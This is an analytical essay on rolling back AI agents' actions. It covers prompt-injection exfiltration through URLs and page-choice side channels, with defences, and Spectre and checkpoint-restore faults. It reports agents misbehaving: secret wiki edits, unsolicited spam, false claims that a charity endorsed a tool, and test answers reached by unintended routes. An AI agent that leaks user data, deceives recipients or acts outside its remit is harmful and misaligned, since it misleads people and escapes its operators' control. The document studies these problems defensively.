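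Lan and colleagues also compared defences, running each one 30 times against one version of the attack. Telling the model never to obey web content reduced successful attacks from 100% to 67%. Labelling web content as untrusted had no effect. A list of permitted domains, enforced outside the model, blocked every attempt. The attacker's domain was not on that list, but a real attacker might use a compromised site that is.

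The setup favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view and the model was small, with almost no protective instructions. The researchers suspect that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested none. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) instead reports that smarter models are less susceptible to simple planted instructions and that most attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but it also has experience with larger models. The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current commercial agents.

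But more persuasive attacks have worked on those agents. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how an e-mail could lead ChatGPT's research agent to take an employee's name and address from an inbox and put them in a URL. OpenAI says one such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, succeeded in half of its tests.

### OpenAI's public-address check

In January 2026 OpenAI described a safeguard that still works when the model has been deceived. The company runs a crawler, a program that records the addresses it finds on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent may load the page. If not, the software either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information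 from the conversation.

The reasoning is that an address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If an attacker gets the agent to add a customer's name to an address, the crawler will almost certainly not have found the resulting address.

OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an address that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them. OpenAI says that by March 2026 the same mechanism covered searches and page visits by its research agent. When the software detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

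This approves most page fetches automatically and prompts only for doubtful ones. It does not delay the fetch in the way that staging delays a file edit. Its only guarantee is that the address itself won't quietly leak the user's data. It does not check whether the page is truthful or contains hostile instructions.

The website still learns which page the agent chose. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker with 36 pages already in the index could assign each one a letter or digit. A deceived agent could then spell out a secret by opening ordinary public pages. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the problem.

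Willison (2026) reports a similar case involving a fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site where the agent's path through the links depended on the information it had about the user. The agent wrote no address of its own, but the links it followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

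### How much a choice of page can carry

Suppose an attacker can see which of N public pages an agent opens. A single visit can distinguish at most N possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If S is the secret and A is the address the agent chooses, then

I(S; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ N

Here I(S; A) is the average information that the address gives about the secret, and H(A) is the uncertainty about which address the agent will choose. On average, an address can't reveal more than H(A), which is greatest when all N pages are equally likely. An honest agent usually reveals far less than the limit, because much of its browsing is predictable or has nothing to do with the secret.

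With 1,024 pages, one visit carries up to 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Two visits in a known order allow

1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576

different sequences. There are only 1,000,000 six-digit codes, so two visits to harmless-looking public pages can encode any of them, including the kind of code that a bank sends to confirm a login. In general, k visits in a known order carry up to k × log₂ N bits.

The order of the page requests matters. Embrace The Red notes that requests may arrive out of sequence, and that a browser may answer a repeated request from its own saved copy without contacting the site. If the attacker can't tell which of two different pages came first, 1,024 pages give only 523,776 pairs, which is too few for every six-digit code, so the agent needs a third visit.

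The blog also suggests barring agents from opening the same address twice in a session. That barely affects the example, because 1,024 × 1,023 is still 1,047,552. The rule matters more for long secrets and small sets of pages. With 36 pages, the agent eventually runs out, so the whole session can carry only about 140 bits, or about 17 characters of ordinary text.

OpenAI's check therefore greatly reduces how much an agent can leak per visit, but it does not stop the leak. An address that the agent writes freely can hold thousands of characters, while a choice among 1,024 existing pages carries 10 bits, little more than one character. At that rate, copying a one-megabyte customer file would take 800,000 visits. The check protects large files well, but it gives much less protection to short secrets such as a password, a diagnosis or the name of a takeover target.

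### Hiding which item is read

Cryptographers have studied whether a reader can hide even the choice of page from the server. *Private Information Retrieval*, first presented in 1995 by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, gives the example of an investor who wants to look up a share price without revealing which company interests them.

They treat the database as a string x of n bits. The user wants the bit at position i, written xᵢ, and sends a query Q that may depend on i and on some random choices r. The user has perfect privacy if, for any two positions i and j and any possible query q,

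Pr[Q(i, r) = q] = Pr[Q(j, r) = q]

The server is then equally likely to receive a given query whichever item the user wants. The request no longer depends on the private fact, which is the exception to the second premise in mathematical form.

Without privacy, the user can send the position and receive the answer, which takes about log₂ n + 1 bits, or 21 for a database of a million bits. Chor and colleagues proved that perfect privacy with a single server requires exchanging at least n bits, as many as downloading the whole database.

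To prove this, suppose that fewer than 2ⁿ different exchanges of messages are possible when the user wants item i. There are 2ⁿ possible databases, so at least two of them, x and y, can produce the same exchange. Since the exchange can't depend on which item the user wants, x and y can also both produce it when the user wants an item on which they differ. But the user works out the answer from the exchange, and the same exchange can't give the right answer for both databases. So there must be at least 2ⁿ possible exchanges, and it takes at least n bits to tell them apart.

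With one server, perfect privacy requires transferring as much data as making a local copy of the database, no matter how many rounds of messages are allowed. That is practical for an encyclopedia but not for the web. Chor and colleagues mention a compromise in which the user reveals which portion of the database holds the item and hides only its position within that portion. With 1,024 equal portions, this discloses up to 10 bits and reduces the download by a factor of 1,024.

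Perfect privacy requires less communication if two servers hold the same database and don't share the queries they receive. In the simplest scheme, the user sends the first server a random set of positions. The second server gets the same set with position i added, or removed if it was already there. Each server replies with one bit indicating whether the database has an odd or even number of ones at the positions in its set. The replies differ exactly when xᵢ, the bit at position i, is 1. Each server receives only a random set, which reveals nothing about i. Describing the sets still takes about n bits per server, but a refined version needs only on the order of n^(1/3) bits in total. An agent could use this only if two independent companies offered identical copies of the database and never shared its queries with each other.

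### What computational schemes change

The lower bound assumes a server with unlimited computing power. If the server can't break a certain kind of encryption, one server is enough and the messages can be much shorter than the database. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky published the first such scheme in 1997. In these schemes the user sends an encrypted position, and the server computes an encrypted answer without learning the position or the answer. They use a weaker definition of privacy, which allows the probabilities to differ as long as no feasible computation can tell queries for different items apart with more than a tiny advantage.

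Although the server saves on communication, it generally has to process the entire database for every query, because skipping an item would reveal that the user didn't want it. Some schemes avoid this by preparing in advance, but this puts a burden on the user. *ZipPIR* (Akhavan Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports a speed of 3 gigabytes per second on a one-gigabyte database, or about a third of a second per query, and the user doesn't have to store any part of the database. An older scheme, SimplePIR, runs at about 10 gigabytes per second, but the user has to store 128 megabytes of data that changes whenever the database does.

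Searching the web privately is harder than privately looking up an item at a known position. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, by Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, describes a search engine for 360 million pages that keeps users' queries hidden from its servers. The user's computer converts the query into a list of numbers representing its meaning and encrypts it, and the servers compare the encrypted list with every page without decrypting it. A search takes 2.7 seconds, 56.9 mebibytes of traffic and 145 seconds of processor time spread over 45 machines. On a standard test, the best result appeared at position 7.7 on average, against 2.3 for a leading search method without privacy. The system does worst on exact names, numbers and addresses, which agents often need.

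The servers still learn when someone searches and how many times. A burst of queries just after a company's board meeting could be informative even if nobody can read them. A server can also store the encrypted queries, which become readable if someone later breaks the encryption. The third premise therefore still applies, although the stored request is useless to the recipient while the encryption holds.

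For agents, the larger privacy gap comes after the search, because the system Henzinger and colleagues built doesn't protect what a user does with the results. When the agent opens a result, it sends an ordinary web request. The site learns which page the agent wanted, and the network operator usually learns which site it visited.

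## Reads that change the source or the reader

Opening a web page can change something on the server as well as inform the server's owner. One request can sign a user out, use up a one-time password or delete a record, even if the agent sent it only to read the page. The read also changes the agent, which now has information that may affect everything it does next. To undo a read completely, a runtime would have to reverse both changes.

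### What the web counts as a safe request

*rfc9110*, a 2022 internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the methods that a web request can use. A client, such as a browser, uses GET to request a page, POST to submit something for the site to process, such as a completed form, and DELETE to request that the site remove something. The standard classes a method as safe if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Of these three, only GET counts as safe. The distinction lets developers build search engines that crawl the web, and browsers that load pages before the user opens them, without fear of breaking anything.

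The definition concerns what the client asks for, and the server may do more. Most servers log every request. A click on an advertisement is usually a GET request, and it often charges the advertiser. The standard counts both requests as safe because the client did not ask for these effects and is not accountable for them. But a runtime needs to determine what a request will do and whether its effects can be undone, regardless of who is accountable.

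Some sites use addresses that contain commands, such as "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such a command when it arrives by GET. Compliance depends on whoever wrote the site's application. General web server software cannot enforce the rule, according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, part of a widely used reference for web developers. So when an agent sends a GET request to an unfamiliar site, its runtime can establish only that the site should treat the request as a read.

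A runtime that holds back every POST request also holds back some searches, because many sites accept long searches by POST when they don't fit well in an address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new method for these searches. A QUERY request carries the search in its body, as POST does, but is defined as safe. The server may still create new pages in response, such as one where the client can collect the results later, so QUERY makes the client's intention clearer without giving the client more control over the server. Under the standard, the server should keep any sensitive information in the search out of the new page's address.

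### Links that act when someone opens them

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that loaded the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Within days it was deleting people's data. Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, reported that users of Backpack, an information organiser made by his company 37signals, had lost pages. The accelerator had followed the "delete" links. It worked from the user's own browser, so a login did not block it, and it bypassed the pop-ups asking users to confirm deletions.

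Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, describes a programmer who could not stay signed in to a web e-mail account, apparently because Google's accelerator kept loading the sign-out link. Google had tried to avoid such links by skipping addresses that contained a question mark, which often precedes a command. Marissa Mayer, a Google director, conceded that this assumption might be wrong.

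The two companies disagreed about who was at fault. Fried accepted that a deletion should technically use a button, which can send a POST request, but argued that Google had to deal with the web as it was. Under the standard of the time, GET "should not" do anything except retrieve. David Heinemeier Hansson, also of 37signals, replied to critics that many developers read this as allowing exceptions behind a login, where only people had clicked links before. The current standard places a firmer duty on site owners, but old applications remain in use.

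An agent that browses through its user's account is in much the same position as the accelerator. It can do better by noticing the word "delete" on a link and not following it. But a link in an email may have no such label, and a harmless-looking address may redirect to one that carries a command.

MDN's *Speculation Rules API* lists addresses that a site should not let browsers load in advance without precautions, including links that sign the user out, add an item to a shopping cart or change the site's language. Some sign-in pages text the user a one-time password as soon as they load, and some news sites deduct from the reader's monthly allowance when an article loads. The blog post *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching* gives the sign-out link as one reason browsers do not load arbitrary links in advance by default.

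MDN also describes a remedy that in effect lets the source stage the read. The browser marks an early request with a header, a short note sent with the request, so the site can send the page but postpone the side effect until the user views it. The news site, for instance, can deliver an article early and deduct it from the allowance only when the reader opens it.

This would be harder to arrange for agents. A browser can keep a page in a hidden store until the user clicks, but an agent needs the contents immediately to choose its next step. The site could postpone the deduction until the agent's task commits, but if the task failed, the agent would have read the article for free, so a publisher has little reason to agree.

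### Searches that become public pages

A search can also create a new web page. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that some shopping sites turn search queries into permanent pages, even when they sell nothing that matches. Anthropic noticed this while testing its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes a query about an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post in October 2006. A shopping site turned it into a page with a valid title and the query's words in its address, apparently to attract visitors from search engines.

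Later agents working on the same questions found these pages. One correctly worked out that other agents had already searched for the same puzzle. A query can reveal how an earlier agent divided up the problem or which answer it suspected, even if the page does not contain the answer. Each run of the test could therefore change the web that the next run used, and restoring the agent's own machine between runs would not prevent this.

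The shopping pages probably had little effect on scores. Anthropic revised the model's BrowseComp results after an improved check found more cases in which the model had reached an answer by an unintended route. The best score for a single agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the score for a team of agents fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the team, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 affected problems, and the agents still solved eight of them. These revisions cover unintended routes in general, so the shopping pages may account for only part of the drop.

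For confidential work, the same mechanism could do more harm. If a site turns the law firm's search about its client's insolvency into a page, anyone can find that page, including the client's creditors. The firm can ask the site to remove it, but copies may remain in search engines and archives. These sites also put the query itself into a public URL, which is the opposite of what Reschke and colleagues recommend.

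Agents with web access may also write to public sites directly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a small programming wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September 2026 and described it as misalignment, meaning the agents had failed to follow human intentions.

### Reads that use something up

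Some services deliberately change the source whenever someone reads from it. For example, a link may work only once so that a stolen copy is useless.

| Read | What changes | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a one-time link | The link stops working | Saving the contents where a rollback cannot erase them |
| Taking a message from a queue that deletes on delivery | Other programs can no longer receive it | A queue that waits for confirmation before deleting |
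| Opening a message that requests a read receipt | The sender learns that someone has opened it, and when | Turning receipts off, where the application allows it |
| Requesting a full credit check | Other lenders can see the enquiry | A preliminary check that other lenders cannot see |

A message queue distributes work among programs. Suppose an agent takes an order from a warehouse queue and makes a mistake, and the runtime rolls back its actions. If the queue deleted the order on delivery, the order is lost and nobody ships the goods. Many queues therefore offer a mode that hides a delivered message from other programs and deletes it only after the recipient confirms the work is done. The runtime can withhold the confirmation until commit, so that after a rollback the order becomes available again. The queue usually hides a message for a limited time, though, so if the agent works too slowly,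 another program may take the same order.

A one-time link stops working once it has been opened, so a colleague who opens it after the agent gets nothing, even if the agent saved the contents. Automatic link previews and e-mail security scanners can use up a link before anyone reads it. To prevent this, some services first show a page with a button and reveal the secret only when the reader presses it. This follows the web standard's distinction between GET and POST requests, since a GET request only fetches the page with the button and a POST request uses up the link.

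Opening a message that has a read receipt leaves the message intact but informs the sender. The agent can restore the mailbox by marking the message as unread, but the sender still knows it was opened. Similarly, asking a dealer for a price on a large block of shares reveals interest in them and can move the price.

In the United States, when someone applies for a loan and the lender checks their credit history, the enquiry stays on their report for up to two years and may slightly lower their credit score. Checking one's own report does not affect the score. An agent told to compare loans could lower its user's score just by requesting firm offers from many lenders, although scoring systems often count several enquiries for the same kind of loan within a short period as one.

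Reading can also block other people temporarily. One developer who commented on Fried's post had built systems in which opening a record for editing locked it, so nobody else could open it. Software that opened every link would lock everything. The system can reverse this by releasing the locks, but people who needed the records in the meantime will still have lost time.

In all these cases, a tool's operator can document what a read will do, and a runtime can apply a suitable rule. An agent on the open web rarely has such documentation.

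### Cutting the agent's context

A person cannot choose to forget a letter they have read, but an AI agent seems able to, because the model works from the text in its context window and the harness can delete that text. On this basis, Zhai and colleagues treat an agent's memory, which they define to include its context, beliefs and accumulated information, as always restorable. They conclude that memory never limits how well an agent can adapt to a changed request.

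For the context window itself they are right. Let c be the text in the context before a read, and r the text that the read adds. After the read, the model chooses its next output with probabilities

P(next output | c, r)

If the harness deletes r, the probabilities return to

P(next output | c)

If an agent reads a misleading web page and does nothing else, cutting the page from its context removes the page's influence completely. The model's output probabilities are then the same as if the agent had never read the page, because the model's weights were fixed in training and do not change while it works.

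But the definition also includes beliefs and accumulated information, which can exist outside the context window. Many agents save notes for later sessions. If the agent writes "the client is close to insolvency" in a memory file, deleting the web page from its context leaves the note in place, and the agent may read it the next morning. A runtime can solve this by keeping the memory file in the same private layer as other files and restoring them together, but it must then track every file, database and helper program where the agent might have stored something.

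Some information never passes through the model's context. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell that tracks what an agent's commands read. An agent can run a script that reads a confidential design document and writes a summary to another file, without the model receiving either text. Cutting the context would not remove this information. The shell therefore gives the summary an information-flow label, which records how secret and how trustworthy its sources were. The label stays with the file when the agent starts a new conversation, so a later command that reads the summary inherits the same restrictions.

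Users have even less control over provider logs. Unless the user runs the model on their own hardware, the company that hosts it receives the context at every step, and deleting the text locally does not delete the company's copies. How long the company keeps them depends on the contract and its own practices. If it later trains a model on them, some of the information may end up in the new model's weights, and deleting it from the context will not remove it from the weights.

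Information from a read can also survive a rollback through the mid-task revisions that Zhai and colleagues want to support. Suppose the agent finds a document about a client's debts, and the user responds by writing "leave the loans out of the report". The system may then cut the context back to a point before the agent found the document but keep the new instruction. The user wrote that instruction because of the deleted text, and the agent can infer from it that there are loans worth leaving out. Keeping the instruction is correct for a system that adapts to its user, but it means the agent's knowledge has not returned to its earlier state.

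### Choices that carry information past a rollback

A single choice by an agent can preserve part of what it read. After an agent reads something secret, a runtime may cut the context so that the agent can safely use the web again. This works if the cut removes every copy of the secret and the agent has no influence over the rollback. If the agent can choose which of eight checkpoints to return to, it could base that choice on the secret, and its position after the rollback would then carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the removed text.

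The same thing happens when a system tries many approaches and keeps the best, even if no one intends a leak. This is a particular problem for test sets, the questions researchers hold back to measure how well a program works on new material.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an agent writes 1,000 programs that each answer using a fixed series of coin flips. Each program gets about 50 answers right on average. The harness scores every program, cuts the agent's context after each attempt, and keeps the highest-scoring program at the end. By luck alone, that program will typically get about 66 answers right, but it would get only about 50 right on 100 new questions.

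The selection of one program from 1,000 can carry up to about 10 bits of information about the correct answers, even though the context contains no description of the questions and the file that holds them has not changed. The test no longer measures that program fairly, and deleting text does not fix this. Researchers need new questions or a way to limit how much each score reveals. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) showed that adding carefully chosen random noise to the reported results lets analysts use the same test data many more times before the results become misleading.

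This matters for agents that explore in parallel. If a runtime starts eight attempts at a task and keeps only the one that passes the tests, it rolls back the files and contexts of the other seven, but its choice still depends on what happened in all eight.

### Spectre and the discarded read

Computer processors had a similar problem long before AI agents did. A processor often reaches a point where the next instruction depends on a condition it has not finished checking. To save time, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and resumes from the correct instruction. This rollback takes a tiny fraction of a second, and for decades designers regarded the discarded work as harmless.

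In 2018 Kocher and colleagues described an attack, called Spectre, that recovers information from this discarded work. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 numbers and checks that a requested position is within the list before reading it:

1. The attacker requests valid positions many times, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position far outside the list, where the program's memory contains a secret byte. A byte has 256 possible values.
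3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret byte and uses its value to select one of 256 places in a second table, which it also reads.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards both results. The program never officially receives the secret.
5. The selected part of the second table remains in the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the secret byte.

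A read that officially never happened has disclosed log₂ 256 = 8 bits, and the attacker can repeat the procedure for the next byte.

The processor's rollback restored every value that a program could read directly, as its designers intended. They did not count the cache's contents as state to restore, because those contents affect only how quickly a program runs. Rolling back only an agent's context window, as if it held everything the agent knows, involves the same kind of omission. It restores the text the model works from but not the other things that text has affected.

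One defence against Spectre is an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check to finish before it reads any further. The instruction slows the processor. It resembles a runtime that checks a web request before sending it, but the processor's problem is easier to contain, because traces in a cache disappear as new data replaces them and the manufacturer can redesign the chip. A query may stay in another company's log for years, on servers that the agent's operator cannot change.

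### Repeating an action after a restore

Cutting the context can also do harm when it works perfectly, because it deletes the agent's record of what it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference number and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob ends up with $1,000.

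The reference number is supposed to prevent this, because the bank treats a second request with the same number as a repeat and does not pay twice. The web standard similarly says that a client may automatically repeat an idempotent request after a lost connection, on the assumption that the repeat is identical. But a restored agent writes a new request with a new reference number instead of resending the old one, so the bank has no reason to reject it. Setting the model to choose its most probable output each time does not reliably help, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

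Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank. All 10 runs in which they restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They also found user or developer reports of similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they examined. These included repeated e-mails and repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

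Ten runs in one setup show that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs in practice. Zheng and colleagues overstate this evidence when they conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore. The result in this example also depends partly on where the checkpoint is. An ordinary program restored to a point before it generated a random number would normally generate a different one too, unless it had saved the first. The harness could avoid this particular duplicate by generating the reference number itself and saving it outside the checkpoint. That would not settle what to do if the restored agent also chose a different amount or recipient.

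A rollback can also appear to restore something the agent has used up. In another of the paper's examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the unused token and directs it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed whenever the server kept its own list of used tokens. The record of used tokens therefore has to be stored where rolling back the agent cannot change it.

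Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, that applies this principle to every irreversible call. It logs these calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the new call has the same purpose as an old one, ACRFence returns the saved reply instead of contacting the bank. If the recipient or another important detail differs, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns the agent about tokens it has already used.

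Zheng and colleagues have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be compromised by an attack. Some cases are hard to judge even in principle. If the user really owes Bob two payments of $500, the software might mistake the second for a repeat and return the old receipt, and Bob would never get the second payment.

Later work lets developers test for the problem systematically. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) defines a formal model of how an agent framework should behave when it resumes, with proofs that a computer can check, and measures five frameworks against it. It also provides a fix for the component that saves and loads checkpoints. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) surveys other recovery systems, including AgentRewind, which saves the agent's context and working environment together. This keeps the agent's memory consistent with its own files,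 but the saved state does not include external records such as a bank's.

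## Messages to people and publication

After a restore, recovery software can query a bank for the payments an agent made. But when an agent writes to a person, the effect is in that person's memory, which no software can check or reset. A runtime can still hold some messages back until the task commits, depending mainly on whether the agent needs a reply before then.

### Messages that can wait and messages that cannot

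Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a second-hand van for at most £9,000, and the seller wants £10,000. The agent offers £8,000. The seller refuses but seems flexible, so the agent offers £8,600. It has to read the next reply before it can decide whether to raise the offer, accept a counter-offer or look elsewhere.

When an outbox returns a stand-in reply, the agent doesn't learn what the seller will accept. It is also hard to prepare a response to every possible answer, because ten plausible answers per round allow 1,000 sequences over three rounds, and the seller may mention something unexpected, such as a faulty gearbox. Only the last message, in which the agent tells the user that it has found a van, can easily wait.

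Suppose a check fails after the second offer and the runtime rolls the task back. The agent loses its record of the negotiation, but the seller still knows that this buyer would pay £8,600. If the agent starts again at £8,000, the seller has little reason to accept less than £8,600.

The offer discloses very little in the sense of the earlier calculations about web pages. If the seller first thought the buyer's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from £7,000 to £10,000, an offer of £8,600 narrows that range from £3,000 to £1,400, which is

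log₂(3,000 / 1,400) ≈ 1.1 bits

But a seller who would have settled for £8,200 can now hold out for £8,600, so disclosing about one bit of information can cost the buyer £400. The number of bits is a useful limit on what an action can disclose, but a poor guide to how much harm the disclosure does.

An agent can sometimes plan its work so that it doesn't need a reply. To arrange a meeting, for example, it could reserve three times in the user's calendar and finish the task by writing a message that asks a colleague to pick one, rather than first asking her when she is free and waiting for an answer. The message can stay in the outbox because none of the agent's other work depends on her choice.

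An agent can hold a finished article for review, but it has to send interview questions before it can write the article. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site whose invented reporters e-mailed questions to real people and used the answers in its articles. One recipient was Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

### Undo send and recall

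Once someone has read a message, they may act on it or pass it on. Suppose an agent wrongly tells a company's staff that the office will close on Friday. By the time it sends a correction, one employee has cancelled a delivery and another has told three customers. The correction reaches the staff, but it doesn't restore the delivery or reach the customers, who aren't on the agent's mailing list.

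The "undo send" feature in e-mail programs works like an outbox with a very short delay. Gmail, for example, holds a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses send, and the user can cancel it during that time. An agent whose task takes two hours would need a two-hour delay for the final check to happen before the message leaves.

Recall comes after delivery and depends on the recipient's system. Microsoft's Outlook can recall a message when the sender and recipient have mailboxes in the same organisation, because that organisation controls both copies. It can't remove a message from a mailbox at another organisation. Many chat applications let a sender delete a message for everyone, but the recipient may already have read it in a notification. Recall can remove copies inside the boundary described earlier, but not the reader's knowledge, which is always outside it.

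### The AI Village e-mails

In December 2025, agents in AI Village sent hundreds of messages, most of which could have waited. AI Village is a project where the non-profit Sage gives agents their own computers, e-mail accounts and a shared goal. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the goal for Christmas week was to do as many kind acts as possible. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

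The agents wrote thank-you e-mails to programmers and teachers who had never contacted them. According to AI Digest's model-written summary, which may contain errors, they checked the Sent folder after each message but got few replies. One agent put "no reply needed" in the subject line, although its message could count only if somebody replied.

*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs one case from the project's logs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, in the data attached to a code change. On Christmas Day, it had entered the address by 18:37, the subject by 18:39 and the text by 18:42. At 18:43 it reported that it had sent the message, and it then began looking for its next recipient.

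The e-mail was therefore an unsent draft for about six minutes, and the agent's next step didn't depend on Pike's answer. A runtime could have held the e-mail with the day's other messages until a person looked at them. Holding messages all week would have conflicted with the goal, because the agents needed replies to know which acts counted.

An outbox built into a mail tool would have missed these messages because the agents sent them through Gmail's web page. To hold them, the runtime would have had to recognise a click on the Send button. The organisers could have held outgoing mail at the server instead, but Willison points out that an agent with a browser could open a free email account elsewhere.

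Pike was furious and said so publicly. Dan Abramov, another programmer, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, wrote back "Stop." The organisers then barred the agents from e-mailing anyone who had not contacted them first, and later from submitting code or comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that they should probably have changed the instructions sooner.

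The new rules protected only future recipients. Apologising to everyone would have meant sending hundreds more unsolicited e-mails. The same difficulty arises at a café in Stockholm with an AI manager. Willison (2026) reports that when the manager makes a mistake in an order, it often sends suppliers several e-mails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. The café may avoid an unwanted delivery, but the correction takes up the suppliers' time.

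Agents in an earlier AI Village campaign also spread false information. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes about 300 e-mails that they tried to send to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or inventions. After the charity Heifer International declined to use the agents' tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, the agents told other charities that Heifer had validated it. Only a few dozen of the e-mails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

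### How much a correction repairs

If the agents had written again to say that Heifer had rejected the tool, some recipients would probably still have thought better of the tool than if they had never heard of it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and then read a correction. Many still mention the materials when asked why the fire spread so quickly.

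Suppose people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100. Those who never heard it give it 20, those who heard it give it 60, and those who heard it and then a correction give it 35. Researchers call the 25-point drop from 60 to 35 the correction effect, and the remaining 15 points above 20 the persistence effect. The persistence effect matters more for comparing compensation with rollback, because a true rollback would return belief to 20.

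Studies express both effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) and *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) each combined earlier experiments. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) recalculated the results of a 2023 analysis of false claims about science.

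| Analysis | Correction effect (d) | Persistence effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | – | about 0.10, converted from a correlation of 0.05 |
| Simmons | 0.48 | 0.39 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a persistence of 0.39 means the average person who has read the correction believes the false claim more strongly than about 65% of people who never heard it. The figure would be 50% with no persistence, 54% with a persistence of 0.10, and 77% with 0.75. The analyses therefore all show some remaining influence, but the amount differs. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages as firm numbers, since they combine very different experiments.

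The 2023 analysis by Chan and Albarracín first appeared to show that corrections of scientific misinformation fail, because its overall effect of 0.11 was too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined the false belief a correction removes with the false belief that remains. In the example above, the method would average 25 for the points removed with minus 15 for the points that remained, giving 5, although the correction removed more than half of the false belief.

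Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied to this criticism by defending pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. They also found signs that researchers leave unsuccessful corrections unpublished, and that those who study persistence leave weak results unpublished. But they put the correction effect alone at 0.39 and said they had never claimed that corrections do nothing. The objection to the pooled figure is sound, and both sides' numbers support the conclusion that corrections reduce false belief but don't eliminate it.

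Corrections usually work less well outside the laboratory. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and reduced belief for claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. A false claim that an agent invents about Heifer falls between the two, because the charity is real but recipients have no long-held belief to defend. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim, and less well after a delay or after people have heard the claim several times. An operator who discovers a false message should therefore correct it quickly and from the same account.

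False claims about a person may be easier to correct. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), participants read short statements about a fictitious man called John, including a bad one, such as that he kicked his dog or had an affair with his best friend's wife. They later read a retraction of the bad statement. Participants fully discounted the statement in two of three experiments, but it still affected their impressions of John in the other. However, they read the retraction minutes after the claim and had no previous opinion of John.

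The effects of negative claims may also last longer than those of positive ones. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19* tested corrected stories about a hospital and found no lasting influence on average, but people who had read a negative story still thought worse of the hospital after the correction.

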